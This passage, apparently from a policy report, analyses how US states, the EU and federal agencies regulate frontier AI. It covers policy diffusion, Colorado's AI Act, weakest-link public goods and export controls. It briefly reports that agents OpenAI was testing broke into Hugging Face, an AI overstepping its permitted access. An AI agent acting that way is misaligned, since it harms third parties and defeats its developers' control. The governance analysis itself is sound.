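Callander and Harstad's remedy is a central government that lets the districts experiment and later imposes one policy on both. The districts compete to have their own policy chosen, so both choose experiments closer to the middle. Callander told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) that such a "clumsy central government" would not usurp the states' power. But the central government must discard one policy even when both succeed, and the remedy strengthens the incentive to experiment only when experiments are more likely to fail than to succeed.

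In Switzerland, Ticino's voters approved a ban on smoking in restaurants in 2006, other cantons followed with their own versions, and a federal law set a national minimum standard in 2010.

New York and Illinois largely copied California's SB 53, so American frontier AI laws don't fit the prediction that states' policies move apart. The model leaves out that AI companies operate in all three states and lobby for similar laws. The hope that Congress will adopt the common text may also draw states together, as in the competition Callander and Harstad describe. But Congress could override the state laws without adopting any of them, and then no state would gain from having tested its rule.

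Copying on this scale limits what anyone can learn. In Cai and Treisman's model, local governments tend to duplicate one another because they all choose the most promising experiment. Three states use the same definition of a reportable incident, so comparing them cannot show whether a different definition would work better. The comparison can still show whether a 72-hour deadline works better than a 15-day one, and Illinois will also test audits, which the other two states lack.

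Theoretical models differ on whether states should resemble one another. In Callander and Harstad's model, some difference is useful because it discourages free-riding. *Laboratories of Democracy*, an article in the *American Economic Journal*, assumes instead that politicians experiment to build their reputations, and finds that decentralisation produces more learning than central government only if districts are similar enough. California's politicians plausibly care about both policy and reputation, so neither model is enough to determine how much states should differ on AI.

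### How fast laws spread

In an early large study, published in 1969, the political scientist Jack Walker followed 88 programmes through the states. He found that the average time from the first adoption to the last fell from about 52 years in the late nineteenth century to about 26 after 1930. Part of that fall is an artefact, because a programme that began in 1940 had only 26 years to spread before his data ended. The time to reach the first twenty states fell much less, from about 23 years to 18. Walker thought that large, rich states usually led and that the others looked to leaders in their own region. According to *The Ties that Bind Us* (LaCombe and Bricker, 2021), researchers often assumed for decades that states copy their neighbours.

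In a 2008 study of smoking rules in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000, Charles Shipan and Craig Volden found evidence that policies spread in four ways. Cities learned from earlier adopters' results, competed with neighbours for business, imitated larger cities, and gave way to pressure from their state governments. The effect of imitation was the shortest-lived, and larger cities were better at learning. Only learning uses the results of an experiment, so a law can spread quickly in the other three ways without anyone knowing whether it works.

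DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, analysed 602 state laws from the 1950s to 2020. Contrary to Walker, they found no evidence that larger or richer states innovate more, although more urban states did. A state's yearly chance of adopting a given law rose from about 3% in the early decades to 5% recently. At a constant 3%, half the states without a law would adopt it in about 23 years, compared with 13 to 14 years at 5%.

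The best predictor of whether a state adopts a law has also changed. Until the 1990s, it was whether nearby states had adopted the law. Since 2000, it has been whether states under the same party's control had. On a common scale, same-party control scored 0.64 in the 2010s for states where one party held the governorship and both chambers, and geographic closeness scored 0.42. More laws now reach 11 to 20 states within ten years, but the share that reach more than 20 has not grown. DellaVigna and Kim do not claim that one state's adoption causes another's, since a shared shock or a shared lobbyist could produce the same pattern.

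Federal money can make copying much faster. When Congress offered to pay at least half the cost of Medicaid, health insurance for people on low incomes, 37 states joined within two years of its start in 1966, and voting patterns did not predict which states joined. States split by party over the 2010 expansion of Medicaid, although its terms were even more generous and Republican states had more residents who would have gained.

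| Law | Starting point | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid, with federal money | January 1966 | 37 states within two years |
| Long-lasting trusts | Delaware, 1995 | 17 more states by the end of 2005 |
| Data-breach notification | California, September 2002 | 47 states by April 2014, all 50 by March 2018 |
| Consumer privacy | California, 2018 | At least 19 states by early 2025 |
| Deepfakes, any kind | Virginia and Texas, 2019 | 47 states by mid-2025 |

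California's data-breach law, in force since July 2003, requires companies to tell people when intruders have obtained their personal data. Few states copied it in the first two years. In February 2005 ChoicePoint, a data broker, admitted that criminals had obtained records on about 145,000 people. It first notified only Californians, because only California's law required it. People elsewhere were angry to learn that they had no such right, and by the end of 2006 more than thirty states had a law. The remaining states took much longer, and Alabama was the last to pass one, in March 2018. Congress has never passed a general data-breach law.

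Deepfakes are images, video or sound that AI has made to resemble a real person. Virginia outlawed sharing sexual deepfakes without consent in 2019, and Texas banned deceptive political ones in video form during the month before an election. By mid-2025 Ballotpedia, an online encyclopaedia of American politics, counted 47 states with at least one deepfake law. Deepfake laws reached that number in about six years, compared with eleven and a half for breach laws. This comparison overstates how quickly deepfake laws spread, because the count combines laws on several subjects. Only a little more than half the states had a law on deepfakes in elections.

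Deepfake laws spread quickly among the states, with most passing in 2024 and 2025. Cheap image generators reached every state at once, so every legislature had local victims, often schoolgirls. In January 2024, fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread online, and New Hampshire voters received calls imitating President Biden's voice. The laws were short and often just extended an existing offence. Most punished the person who made or shared the fake, so large companies had less reason to fight them. Politicians of both parties could also picture themselves as targets. Kohler (2025) notes in *Technology Federalism* that California and Florida both required labels on certain AI-made political advertisements in 2024.

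Frontier AI laws lack most of these advantages. They are technical, they impose duties on companies with lobbyists, and the harm they address has mostly not happened yet. They have still spread quickly among politically similar states. Illinois's legislature sent its bill to the governor nine months after Newsom signed SB 53. DellaVigna and Kim's figures suggest that the laws will be slow to spread much beyond that group unless Congress pays states to adopt them or a public disaster prompts states to act, as the ChoicePoint breach did.

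### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 is an example of a state experiment that ended before the law took effect. Kohler describes Colorado as the first to require both developers and users of "high-risk" AI to take care to avoid discrimination. The law covered systems that materially affect decisions about jobs, loans, housing, schooling and similar matters. It also required risk-management programmes and yearly impact assessments, much as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect.

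| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Polis signs the Act, due to take effect on 1 February 2026 |
| Spring 2025 | Legislators fail to agree on amendments |
| August 2025 | A special session fails too, but moves the date to 30 June 2026 |
| April 2026 | A federal court suspends enforcement |
| 9 May 2026 | The legislature passes a replacement |
| 14 May 2026 | Polis signs it |
| 1 January 2027 | The replacement takes effect |

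HR Dive reported that the five-month delay gave legislators another chance to rewrite the law. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes attempts to do so over two years and three legislative sessions. Meanwhile, the Justice Department and xAI joined a lawsuit against the law, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing for No Longer Exists* (2026). Being first made Colorado the obvious state to sue, a disadvantage one would expect from Rose-Ackerman's argument.

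The replacement covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people. It drops the duty of care, risk-management programmes and impact assessments, as IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* explains. Companies must instead tell people about the system, explain adverse decisions, let people correct wrong data and offer human review. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many of the most likely users are exempt and that individuals cannot sue. The attorney general must write detailed rules before the law takes effect.

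Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) confirms that Colorado's 2024 Act will never take effect, so nobody will learn from it whether impact assessments reduce discrimination or are as burdensome as companies feared. The EU will not provide this evidence soon, because it has postponed its own high-risk duties to December 2027. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in early 2025, a year before Colorado's Act was due to start, so legislators had no results by which to judge the text they were copying. The governor vetoed the bill.

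One can defend Colorado's legislators. The governor had doubted the original law, and they repaired it before it could do damage, with support from both parties. But they worked from predictions and lobbying, as any legislature does. Other states learned which duties provoke the strongest resistance, which helps in passing a bill, but they learned little about whether the bill would help anybody.

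Rubenstein (2025), in *Federalism & Algorithms*, defends state AI laws for reasons that do not depend on experiments. Because Americans disagree about what AI policy should achieve, he values a system in which no single institution controls the outcome, even if it is inefficient. Congress considered dozens of AI bills in 2023 and 2024 but enacted none that regulated private companies, so the alternative to an untested state law was often no law. That is a good reason to let states legislate, but it does not ensure that their laws will improve with experience.

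### How many models one experiment takes

An experiment with a law lasts from the bill to the first evidence of the law's effects. Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in less than five months, so it is cautious to assume that a leading developer announces a new generation every three months.

| Law | Bill introduced | In force | First evidence | Months | Model generations |
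|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | January 2025 | January 2026 | First yearly incident report, due in 2027 | At least 24 | At least 8 |
| Colorado's AI law | April 2024 | January 2027 | January 2029, assuming a year of use and a year of study | 57 | 19 |
| Data-breach law, California | February 2002 | July 2003 | Study published in 2011 | About 108 | 36 |

In their 2011 study, Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated that breach laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6%. They could measure this by comparing states, because states had adopted the laws at different times. State experiments should produce this kind of evidence if Brandeis is right, but by 2011 more than forty states had already passed breach laws without it.

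SB 53 is the quickest case, and its first report will only count and summarise incidents. Judging whether the law makes catastrophes less likely would take far longer, because catastrophes are rare and a few years without one prove little.

Lessons about technical thresholds will be out of date after such a delay. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations because in 2025 that figure roughly separated the most capable models from the rest. But Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Over the 24 months from SB 53's introduction to its first report, the requirement would fall to an eighth. A model trained with about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations could then match one that needed 10²⁶ at the start, and the law would not cover it. A legislature that copied the number in 2027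 because it had worked in 2025 would be adopting an outdated threshold. Thresholds based on test scores can become outdated even sooner, as the quick defeat of AISI's hardest cyber range suggests.

Lessons about reporting formats last longer because they depend mostly on how companies and agencies behave. If Cal OES staff find that a 15-day reporting deadline is too long, or that companies redact the important parts, that finding will still hold when models are far more capable. Much of what states learn about auditing will also last. From 2028, Illinois will learn whether outside auditors can get the files they need and stay independent of the companies that pay them. But the tests auditors run on the models themselves will need constant replacement.

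Within three weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, and without any formal study, California officials found that SB 53's definition of a reportable incident left out the Hugging Face break-in. New York's law uses the same definition, but its legislature had already finished its regular session for the year and would need a special session to correct the text before the law takes effect.

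## When the fastest jurisdiction is enough and when the slowest decides

Having many governments helps with reporting rules. A gap in New York's rules does limited harm if California closes the same gap, because OpenAI then has to tell at least one government. But having many governments hurts with rules on publishing model weights, because anybody can download the file, so a gap in one country's rules can harm every country.

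### Dikes and missiles

The economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out the economics of this difference in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), a study of public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to provide them. Economists had usually assumed that the amount available, X, is the sum of what each member of a community contributes. Hirshleifer added two other rules for determining X.

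- Under the weakest-link rule, X is the smallest contribution. On a low-lying island where each owner builds the dike along their own stretch of coast, the sea comes in at the lowest dike.
- Under the best-shot rule, X is the largest contribution. If several batteries fire at one incoming missile, only the most accurate shot matters.

Suppose three states put 2, 5 and 9 units of effort into a task. The total is 16, the weakest link is 2 and the best shot is 9. If the middle state raises its effort from 5 to 8, the total rises to 19, but the other two figures don't change.

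The rule also affects how tempting it is to let others do the work. Under the weakest-link rule, an owner who builds a low dike gets flooded too, so shirking gains little. When only the best effort counts, the others are wasted, so each government would rather leave the work to another. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found in laboratory tests that free-riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under best shot.

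Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) apply the same categories to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They count technical breakthroughs as best-shot problems, and basic monitoring wherever companies develop or deploy AI as a weakest-link problem. The table extends these categories to the tasks governments face after a capability jump.

| Task | Rule | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
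| Test a new model and publish a warning | Best shot | One government with access to the model |
| Make a large developer publish its safety plans or accept an audit | Best shot | One government whose market or territory the developer won't give up |
| Repair hospital networks | Each place protects mainly itself | Every government, for its own hospitals |
| Keep dangerous weights from being published | Weakest link | Every government with a capable developer |
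| Stop a developer from moving to escape a rule | Weakest link | Every government that could host it |

Once AISI had published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra, an official in Lisbon could read them, and repeating the test in Portugal would have added little. The theory's warning also fits this case, since very few governments have built an institute that can run such tests.

Open-weight models are the hardest case because they have to be controlled before release. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that their developers often cannot monitor how people use them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness, in which developers could share a model more widely the stronger their evidence that it is safe. That could work well inside one country, but a developer elsewhere could still publish an equally capable model.

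Not every country can weaken overall protection today, because few have a developer near the frontier. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that only the EU had binding general rules in all four areas it examined, while one jurisdiction had no governance of general-purpose AI. By Hirshleifer's rule, the level of protection across the twenty is therefore zero, but that matters little while such places cannot produce a dangerous model. The United States and China can produce one, and Chatham House, a London think tank, considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for both at present. Washington can regulate its companies at home if it wants to, and Beijing cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights. The number of countries able to weaken protection will also grow, because the computing needed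 for a given level of performance keeps falling.

Hirshleifer's theory predicts less free-riding here, which seems to offer some hope. He thought disasters resemble weakest-link problems, which would explain why people behave so unselfishly in them. But the islanders all lose when a dike fails, whereas a government with lenient AI rules may gain jobs and tax revenue long before anything goes wrong. The islanders can also see how high the water is, while governments may not know how close they are to an AI disaster. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites climate experiments in which cooperation collapsed when players understood the stakes but did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay.

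### The first state and the last

If each of the 50 US states independently has a 10% chance of acting in a given year, the chance that at least one acts is 99.5% (1 − 0.9⁵⁰).

The waiting times follow from nearly the same assumption, that each state acts at a constant rate of 0.1 a year. While all 50 states have yet to act, their combined rate is 5 a year, so the first acts after a fifth of a year on average. The second takes another 1/4.9 of a year on average, the third another 1/4.8, and so on, until the last state takes another ten years.

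| State to act | Average time from the start |
|---|---|
| 1st | 0.2 years (about ten weeks) |
| 25th | 6.8 years |
| 45th | 22 years |
| 50th | 45 years |

If a dangerous capability becomes widely available after 6 to 12 months, between two and five states will have acted by then. That is plenty for an audit requirement but nearly useless for a ban on publishing weights. For the last state to be expected to act within two years, states would need an average response time of a little over five months, which is faster than the EU managed with its Digital Omnibus.

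Doubling the number of states to 100 would halve the wait for the first to act, to about five weeks, but lengthen the wait for the last from 45 years to 52. More jurisdictions therefore help with problems that one state can solve and slightly worsen those that require every state to act.

Real states do not act independently, and that changes both ends of the table. Their legislative calendars overlap. When all 50 legislatures can act, the chance that at least one does so within six months is 92%, but it falls to 39% in the second half of the year, when only about ten can. States also respond to the same news. Suppose each state has a 20% chance of acting in years when AI is in the news and none in other years, and the two kinds of year are equally common. Each state's average chance is still 10% a year, but the chance that at least one state acts in a given year drops from 99.5% to 50%.

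Copying shortens the wait for the slowest state. If the first law triples the rate at which the others act, the last state follows after about 15 years instead of 45. Data-breach laws took almost exactly 15 years to reach all 50 states. Federal money did not prevent long delays either, since Arizona stayed out of Medicaid until 1982.

The model still underestimates how long all 50 states would take to act, because it assumes that each one eventually will. A state that profits from being the exception may have a rate of acting close to zero, and then the average wait for all 50 has no useful upper limit.

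### When one rule reaches everyone

A best-shot rule has to bind companies whose products people use elsewhere. For example, Congress allowed California to set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, and carmakers met them rather than lose Californian buyers. Other states later adopted the same limits. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect". It depends on a large, rich market and on companies finding it cheaper to meet one strict standard than to make two versions of a product. Companies that already comply may also lobby for the rule elsewhere, to burden their rivals. In the 1980s, German carmakers that were already building cleaner cars for the American market supported strict limits in Europe.

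Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, made a similar argument about the EU in a 2012 article and then in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). EU rules spread, she argued, under five conditions:

1. The EU market is too big for companies to abandon.
2. The regulator has the expertise and legal power to enforce its rules.
3. It is willing to make them strict.
4. They protect something that can't easily move away, such as consumers.
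5. Companies cannot cheaply keep separate versions for strict and lenient markets.

Frontier AI only partly meets the last condition. Training a model costs too much to repeat for each country, so rules on testing, documentation or the security of model weights in effect protect users everywhere. But a company can switch off a feature for Italy alone, so rules about personal data or an app's design tend to stay local.

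*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argued that a wider territorial scope makes a law more likely to have a worldwide effect because the law then covers a larger market. The AI Act applies to a foreign company that sells a recruitment tool to European employers, although it reaches abroad less than the GDPR does.

### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as both the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and the public summary that the EU's code of practice asks for. Its coverage depends on the model, not on where the customer lives. It uses California's definition of catastrophe and also covers "harmful manipulation", a risk on the European list but not on California's.

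Anthropic's documents show a similar European influence. Its own framework, introduced in December 2025, listed cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, days before the AI Office could enforce the Act, Anthropic had added harmful manipulation. The company does not say why, but the EU's code is the most likely reason.

These are real California and Brussels effects, but small so far. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said in Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) that the companies covered by SB 53 were "basically already doing these things". Anthropic agrees that the law formalises existing practices, but argues that companies can no longer quietly drop them when competition intensifies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five large developers published fuller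 frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Meta was among them, although it had refused to sign the EU's code in 2025. But the institute found that the frameworks have "weak teeth", in some cases because they lack numerical thresholds or truly independent audits.

Illinois may have a larger effect through its yearly audits, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first that any state requires. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, the law applies to Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which has its headquarters there. A developer that does business in all three states has to satisfy the strictest version of each duty, so for disclosure, at least, the strictest state already sets the standard. Illinois requires the audits, while New York has the shorter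 reporting deadline and, as METR notes, a more detailed framework.

Companies also hold products back from strict markets. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and found that 11% arrived late or not at all in the EU, compared with 7% in the UK. Meta's share was the highest, at about 26% in the EU.

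Regulation seems to have been the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases, and data protection was the most common obstacle. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model, but this is weak reassurance because the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months and were not yet enforceable. Britain has similar data protection law, so GovAI attributes the difference to tougher enforcement and slower official guidance in the EU.

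Features are easier to withhold than models. In June 2026 Apple said it could not launch its new AI version of Siri on iPhones in the EU, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won't Engage* (2026). The dispute was over the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, not a safety rule. Such delays may also be a bargaining tactic, experts told Euronews (2024) when OpenAI launched a voice feature in Britain but not in the EU.

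The evidence suggests that developers apply duties about risk assessment and documentation worldwide, but respond to duties about data and product design by leaving features out. A strict rule on dangerous capabilities, such as a ban on releasing a model that fails an evaluation, would be a much harder test of the Brussels effect, and no jurisdiction has tried one yet.

### Leaving, and threatening to leave

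Vogel called the opposite pull the "Delaware effect", after the state where most large American companies have their legal seat. Delaware attracts them with laws and courts that managers like, and other states are under pressure to match it. In January 2024 a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla. Tesla's shareholders voted that June to move its legal seat to Texas, and other companies considered leaving. In March 2025, about fourteen months after the ruling, Delaware responded to this competition by loosening its rules on deals with controlling shareholders.

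A company can move its legal seat with little more than a shareholder vote, but an AI developer would have to move its researchers and would gain little by it. The duties in Illinois and New York already reach companies based elsewhere, so a developer can escape them only by giving up customers there. California, New York and Illinois together have about a fifth of the American population.

Companies have threatened to leave more often than they have left. In 2023, according to DW, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the company would try to comply with the planned AI Act but might stop operating in Europe if it could not. He withdrew the threat within days. Three years later, OpenAI was citing the EU's code at the start of its own framework. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco. This is modest evidence, because a light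 law gives companies little reason to leave.

Fear of losing companies probably weakens rules more than actual relocations do. *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations* reports that the EU delayed and softened parts of the AI Act after businesses and policymakers argued that it made European companies less competitive. Missing technical standards were another reason. In California, legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 and set a much higher bar for reportable incidents than in earlier drafts, according to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025). CSIS notes that SB 1047 would also have put duties on computing providers and auditors, while the laws that California and New York eventually adopted bind only developers.

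This is not a race to the bottom among the states. Illinois adopted audits within ten months of California dropping them, and California's December bills are stricter than SB 53. The pressure to lower standards may be stronger between companies. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's proposals would let a developer lower its required safeguards if a rival passed the same capability threshold without them. A single careless developer could then lower the standard for careful ones, even if it never published its weights.

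### Depending on California

The United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney counts 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies in California, the same figure Newsom cited when he vetoed SB 1047. Singer and Phillips-Robins regard California and the federal government as the two jurisdictions best able to bind frontier developers.

The other 49 states can impose disclosure or audits on companies that want to sell to their residents. But an order to shut down a model inside a laboratory, or to admit evaluators, works best where the company's staff and offices are. If only one state can realistically enforce such an order, and it acts at the average rate of 0.1 a year, the expected wait is ten years rather than ten weeks. California is quicker than average, having passed two frontier AI bills in thirteen months. Even so, the other states cannot really take its place when its legislature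 is away or its governor hesitates, and a federal law that overrode California's would remove the most capable state authority.

Other states have some leverage over developers because they host data centres. xAI trains models in Memphis, Tennessee, and OpenAI uses a large data centre in Abilene, Texas. Neither state has a frontier AI law, but each controls land use and has some say over electricity. Those powers could matter if a developer ignored an order from California.

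California's reach is limited. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that DeepSeek's latest models fell below SB 53's computing threshold, although US government tests found them far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. California also could not, in practice, enforce a shutdown order in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based.

Switzerland has neither a frontier developer nor a large market. Its population of nine million is about 2% of the EU's 450 million, so a developer facing a costly Swiss rule could choose not to offer its models there. Switzerland still benefits considerably from safety work done elsewhere, without legislating itself. Swiss hospitals can read OpenAI's framework and AISI's test results, and they use models that Californian and European rules have made somewhat safer. Swiss companies that sell AI tools to EU customers have to follow the AI Act regardless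 of Swiss law.

Switzerland also bears some of the drawbacks of other governments' choices. According to FoxxeLabs' company blog post *Google Excludes EEA from Personal Intelligence*, Google left Switzerland, the EU and Britain out of an AI feature it launched in April 2026. The post attributes this to the EU's AI Act, but that Act does not apply in Switzerland or Britain, so data protection is a more plausible cause. In a more serious case, GovAI reports that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model and the restricted version of Mythos, and suggests that American security concerns may now limit European access to frontier AI more than European regulation does. A hospital in Bern that loses such a model can no longer use it to find weaknesses in its own network, while attackers may still obtain an equivalent.

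On the weakest-link problems, Switzerland mainly needs to avoid becoming the lenient exception. It is better placed to become one than its size suggests, because Google and Anthropic employ researchers in Zurich, and in 2025 Swiss universities used a public supercomputer in Lugano to train Apertus, a language model whose weights anybody can download. Apertus is far below the frontier and poses no comparable danger. But if the computing needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, a project with one sixty-fourth of the computing it needs today will have enough in four years. The law that the federal government plans to put out for consultation in 2027 is not expected to specify when a model with such an ability should stay unpublished.

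## Whether one central government would be faster

When one careless government can undo the work of the others, an obvious remedy is to let a single government decide for everyone. A central government doesn't have to consult cantons or wait for fifty legislatures to convene, so it should be able to respond faster. The release of ChatGPT is a fairly clean test of this, because governments everywhere learned of it within a few weeks. The table lists each place's first binding measure on the developers of such models.

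| Government | First binding measure | Months after ChatGPT's launch |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority | Order to stop processing Italian users' data, March 2023 | 4 |
| China | Interim rules on generative AI, August 2023 | 8.5 |
| United States (federal) | Duty to report on the largest models, January 2024 | 14 |
| European Union | AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, August 2025 | 32 |
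| California | SB 53, January 2026 | 37 |
| Britain | No law on frontier models by the end of 2025 | More than 37 |

China and the American federal government acted well before the EU and California. But Britain acted last despite also having a strong central government, and Italy's regulator acted first despite working inside a federal system. The measures also differ a great deal. Italy's order was about privacy, whereas the AI Act requires safety work on the models themselves.

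The type of authority seems to matter more than centralisation. The three fastest measures all came from regulators or executives using existing laws. The EU and California had to write new laws, and Britain had only promised one. Six cases are too few to settle the matter, but Washington's record since 2023 fits this pattern.

### What Washington has done since 2023

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order gave developers training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California later used, 90 days to start reporting their training runs and safety tests to the government. It did not need a vote in Congress, so it was quick to issue and easy to undo. When President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the reporting duty had lasted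 just under a year. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports but never finished it.

For the rest of 2025 the federal government put more effort into stopping state rules than into writing its own. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, describes this effort in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026). The House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. The White House then tried and failed to add the ban to a defence bill. In December, Trump signed an order that directed the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money.

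An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed his order. The Justice Department did join the lawsuit against Colorado's AI Act, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress to override state AI laws. According to Biometric Update, the framework would let states keep their general laws on fraud and child protection and control their own use of AI. It would bar them from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

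The administration's attitude changed after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), by a lawyer at the think tank LawAI, describes the executive order that followed 56 days later, on 2 June. The order called for a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency (NSA), to test frontier models' hacking abilities before release. In September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to the Senate that voluntary agreements of this kind reach only as far as the companies allow (ARI, 2026).

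On Friday 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department took a much more forceful step, using export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported that night. The ban covered the company's own foreign employees, according to DW, and officials also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The department ended the controls on 30 June, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026) records.

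A federal order bound the leading developer 66 days after 7 April. No state or EU institution had done anything comparable by then. Export controls belong to the federal government, so California could not have issued the same order. The order is the best evidence from the AI record that a central executive can act quickly.

However, the order lasted 18 days and created no lasting rule. Bullock takes no position on whether it was justified, but calls its legal basis improvised and possibly doubtful, and objects that Anthropic had no proper chance to contest the order. The order dealt with who could use a finished model. Less than two weeks after it ended, agents that OpenAI was testing in its own laboratory broke into Hugging Face. Neither the export order nor the request to OpenAI addressed that kind of danger.

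### The request to pause cryptography research

In late 2026 the government apparently tried to slow the research itself. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. The private talks had been going on since the summer. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, and VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did.

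*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays the New York Times's report that the NSA wanted the two companies to stop this research and leave any further work to a small team working closely with the agency. The companies replied in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, that the findings posed no immediate threat, and that they had restricted access to them. They did not announce a pause. Three days later the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for one, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

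If the reports are right, companies chose to tell officials about this capability before it did any damage, which is a better start than in the Hugging Face incident. But months seem to have passed between the first conversations and the request, and under the test used here, a request that a company can decline does not complete the response.

VandeHei also writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, the federal government has been faster than its public record suggests. VandeHei calls the handling of the encryption findings smart and proactive, but outsiders cannot check how long these decisions took or whether they were good ones. A company whose model the government rejected or pulled back could hardly complain in public, and neither could anyone who thought the agency had let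 a dangerous one through.

### The bills in Congress

Five proposals for a lasting federal rule appeared between June and November 2026. They differ most in how they would affect the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

| Proposal (2026) | What it would add | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft of 4 June | Safety frameworks, incident reports, licensed outside verifiers | Overrides laws on AI development for three years |
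| FRONTIER Act, 23 July | Much the same, plus emergency orders against a model | Bars new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Senate draft, September | Duty of care, power to block a release | Overrides state laws |
| FRONTIER Act revision, November | Evaluators inside the largest laboratories, reports of near misses, power to pause models | Meant to keep stricter state laws |
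| SAFE AI Act, outline of 19 November | Safety frameworks, incident reports, emergency power | Sets a minimum that states can exceed |

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote the first draft. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes it as nearly all-encompassing, with chapters on the workforce and cybersecurity as well as frontier models. The disputed clause would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. According to Roll Call (2026), Trahan's office said this included a California law on publishing summaries of training data, so the clause went beyond catastrophic risk. Bullock thinks it was even broader than its defenders believed. No existing federal law uses the quoted phrase, so courts would have had no precedent for reading it narrowly.

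At METR's latest doubling time, AI models' time horizons would double ten times within the three-year limit, growing about a thousandfold. States would have had to wait until the limit expired to act, even if the federal rules turned out to miss something important.

The July bill was narrower. Obernolte and five co-sponsors introduced it as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) says that its preemption clause targeted California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. In exchange, developers would have had to report any loss of control over a model. This requirement would have closed the gap that let the Hugging Face break-in go unreported in California, but the bill would also have stopped states from closing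 the next gap themselves.

Senators John Thune (the majority leader), Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their own AI bill. Stan (2026) relays a Reuters report that the government could stop a model's release under the bill, and that the company could then go to federal court (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The senators had not agreed on how much power the government should have and had not published a text.

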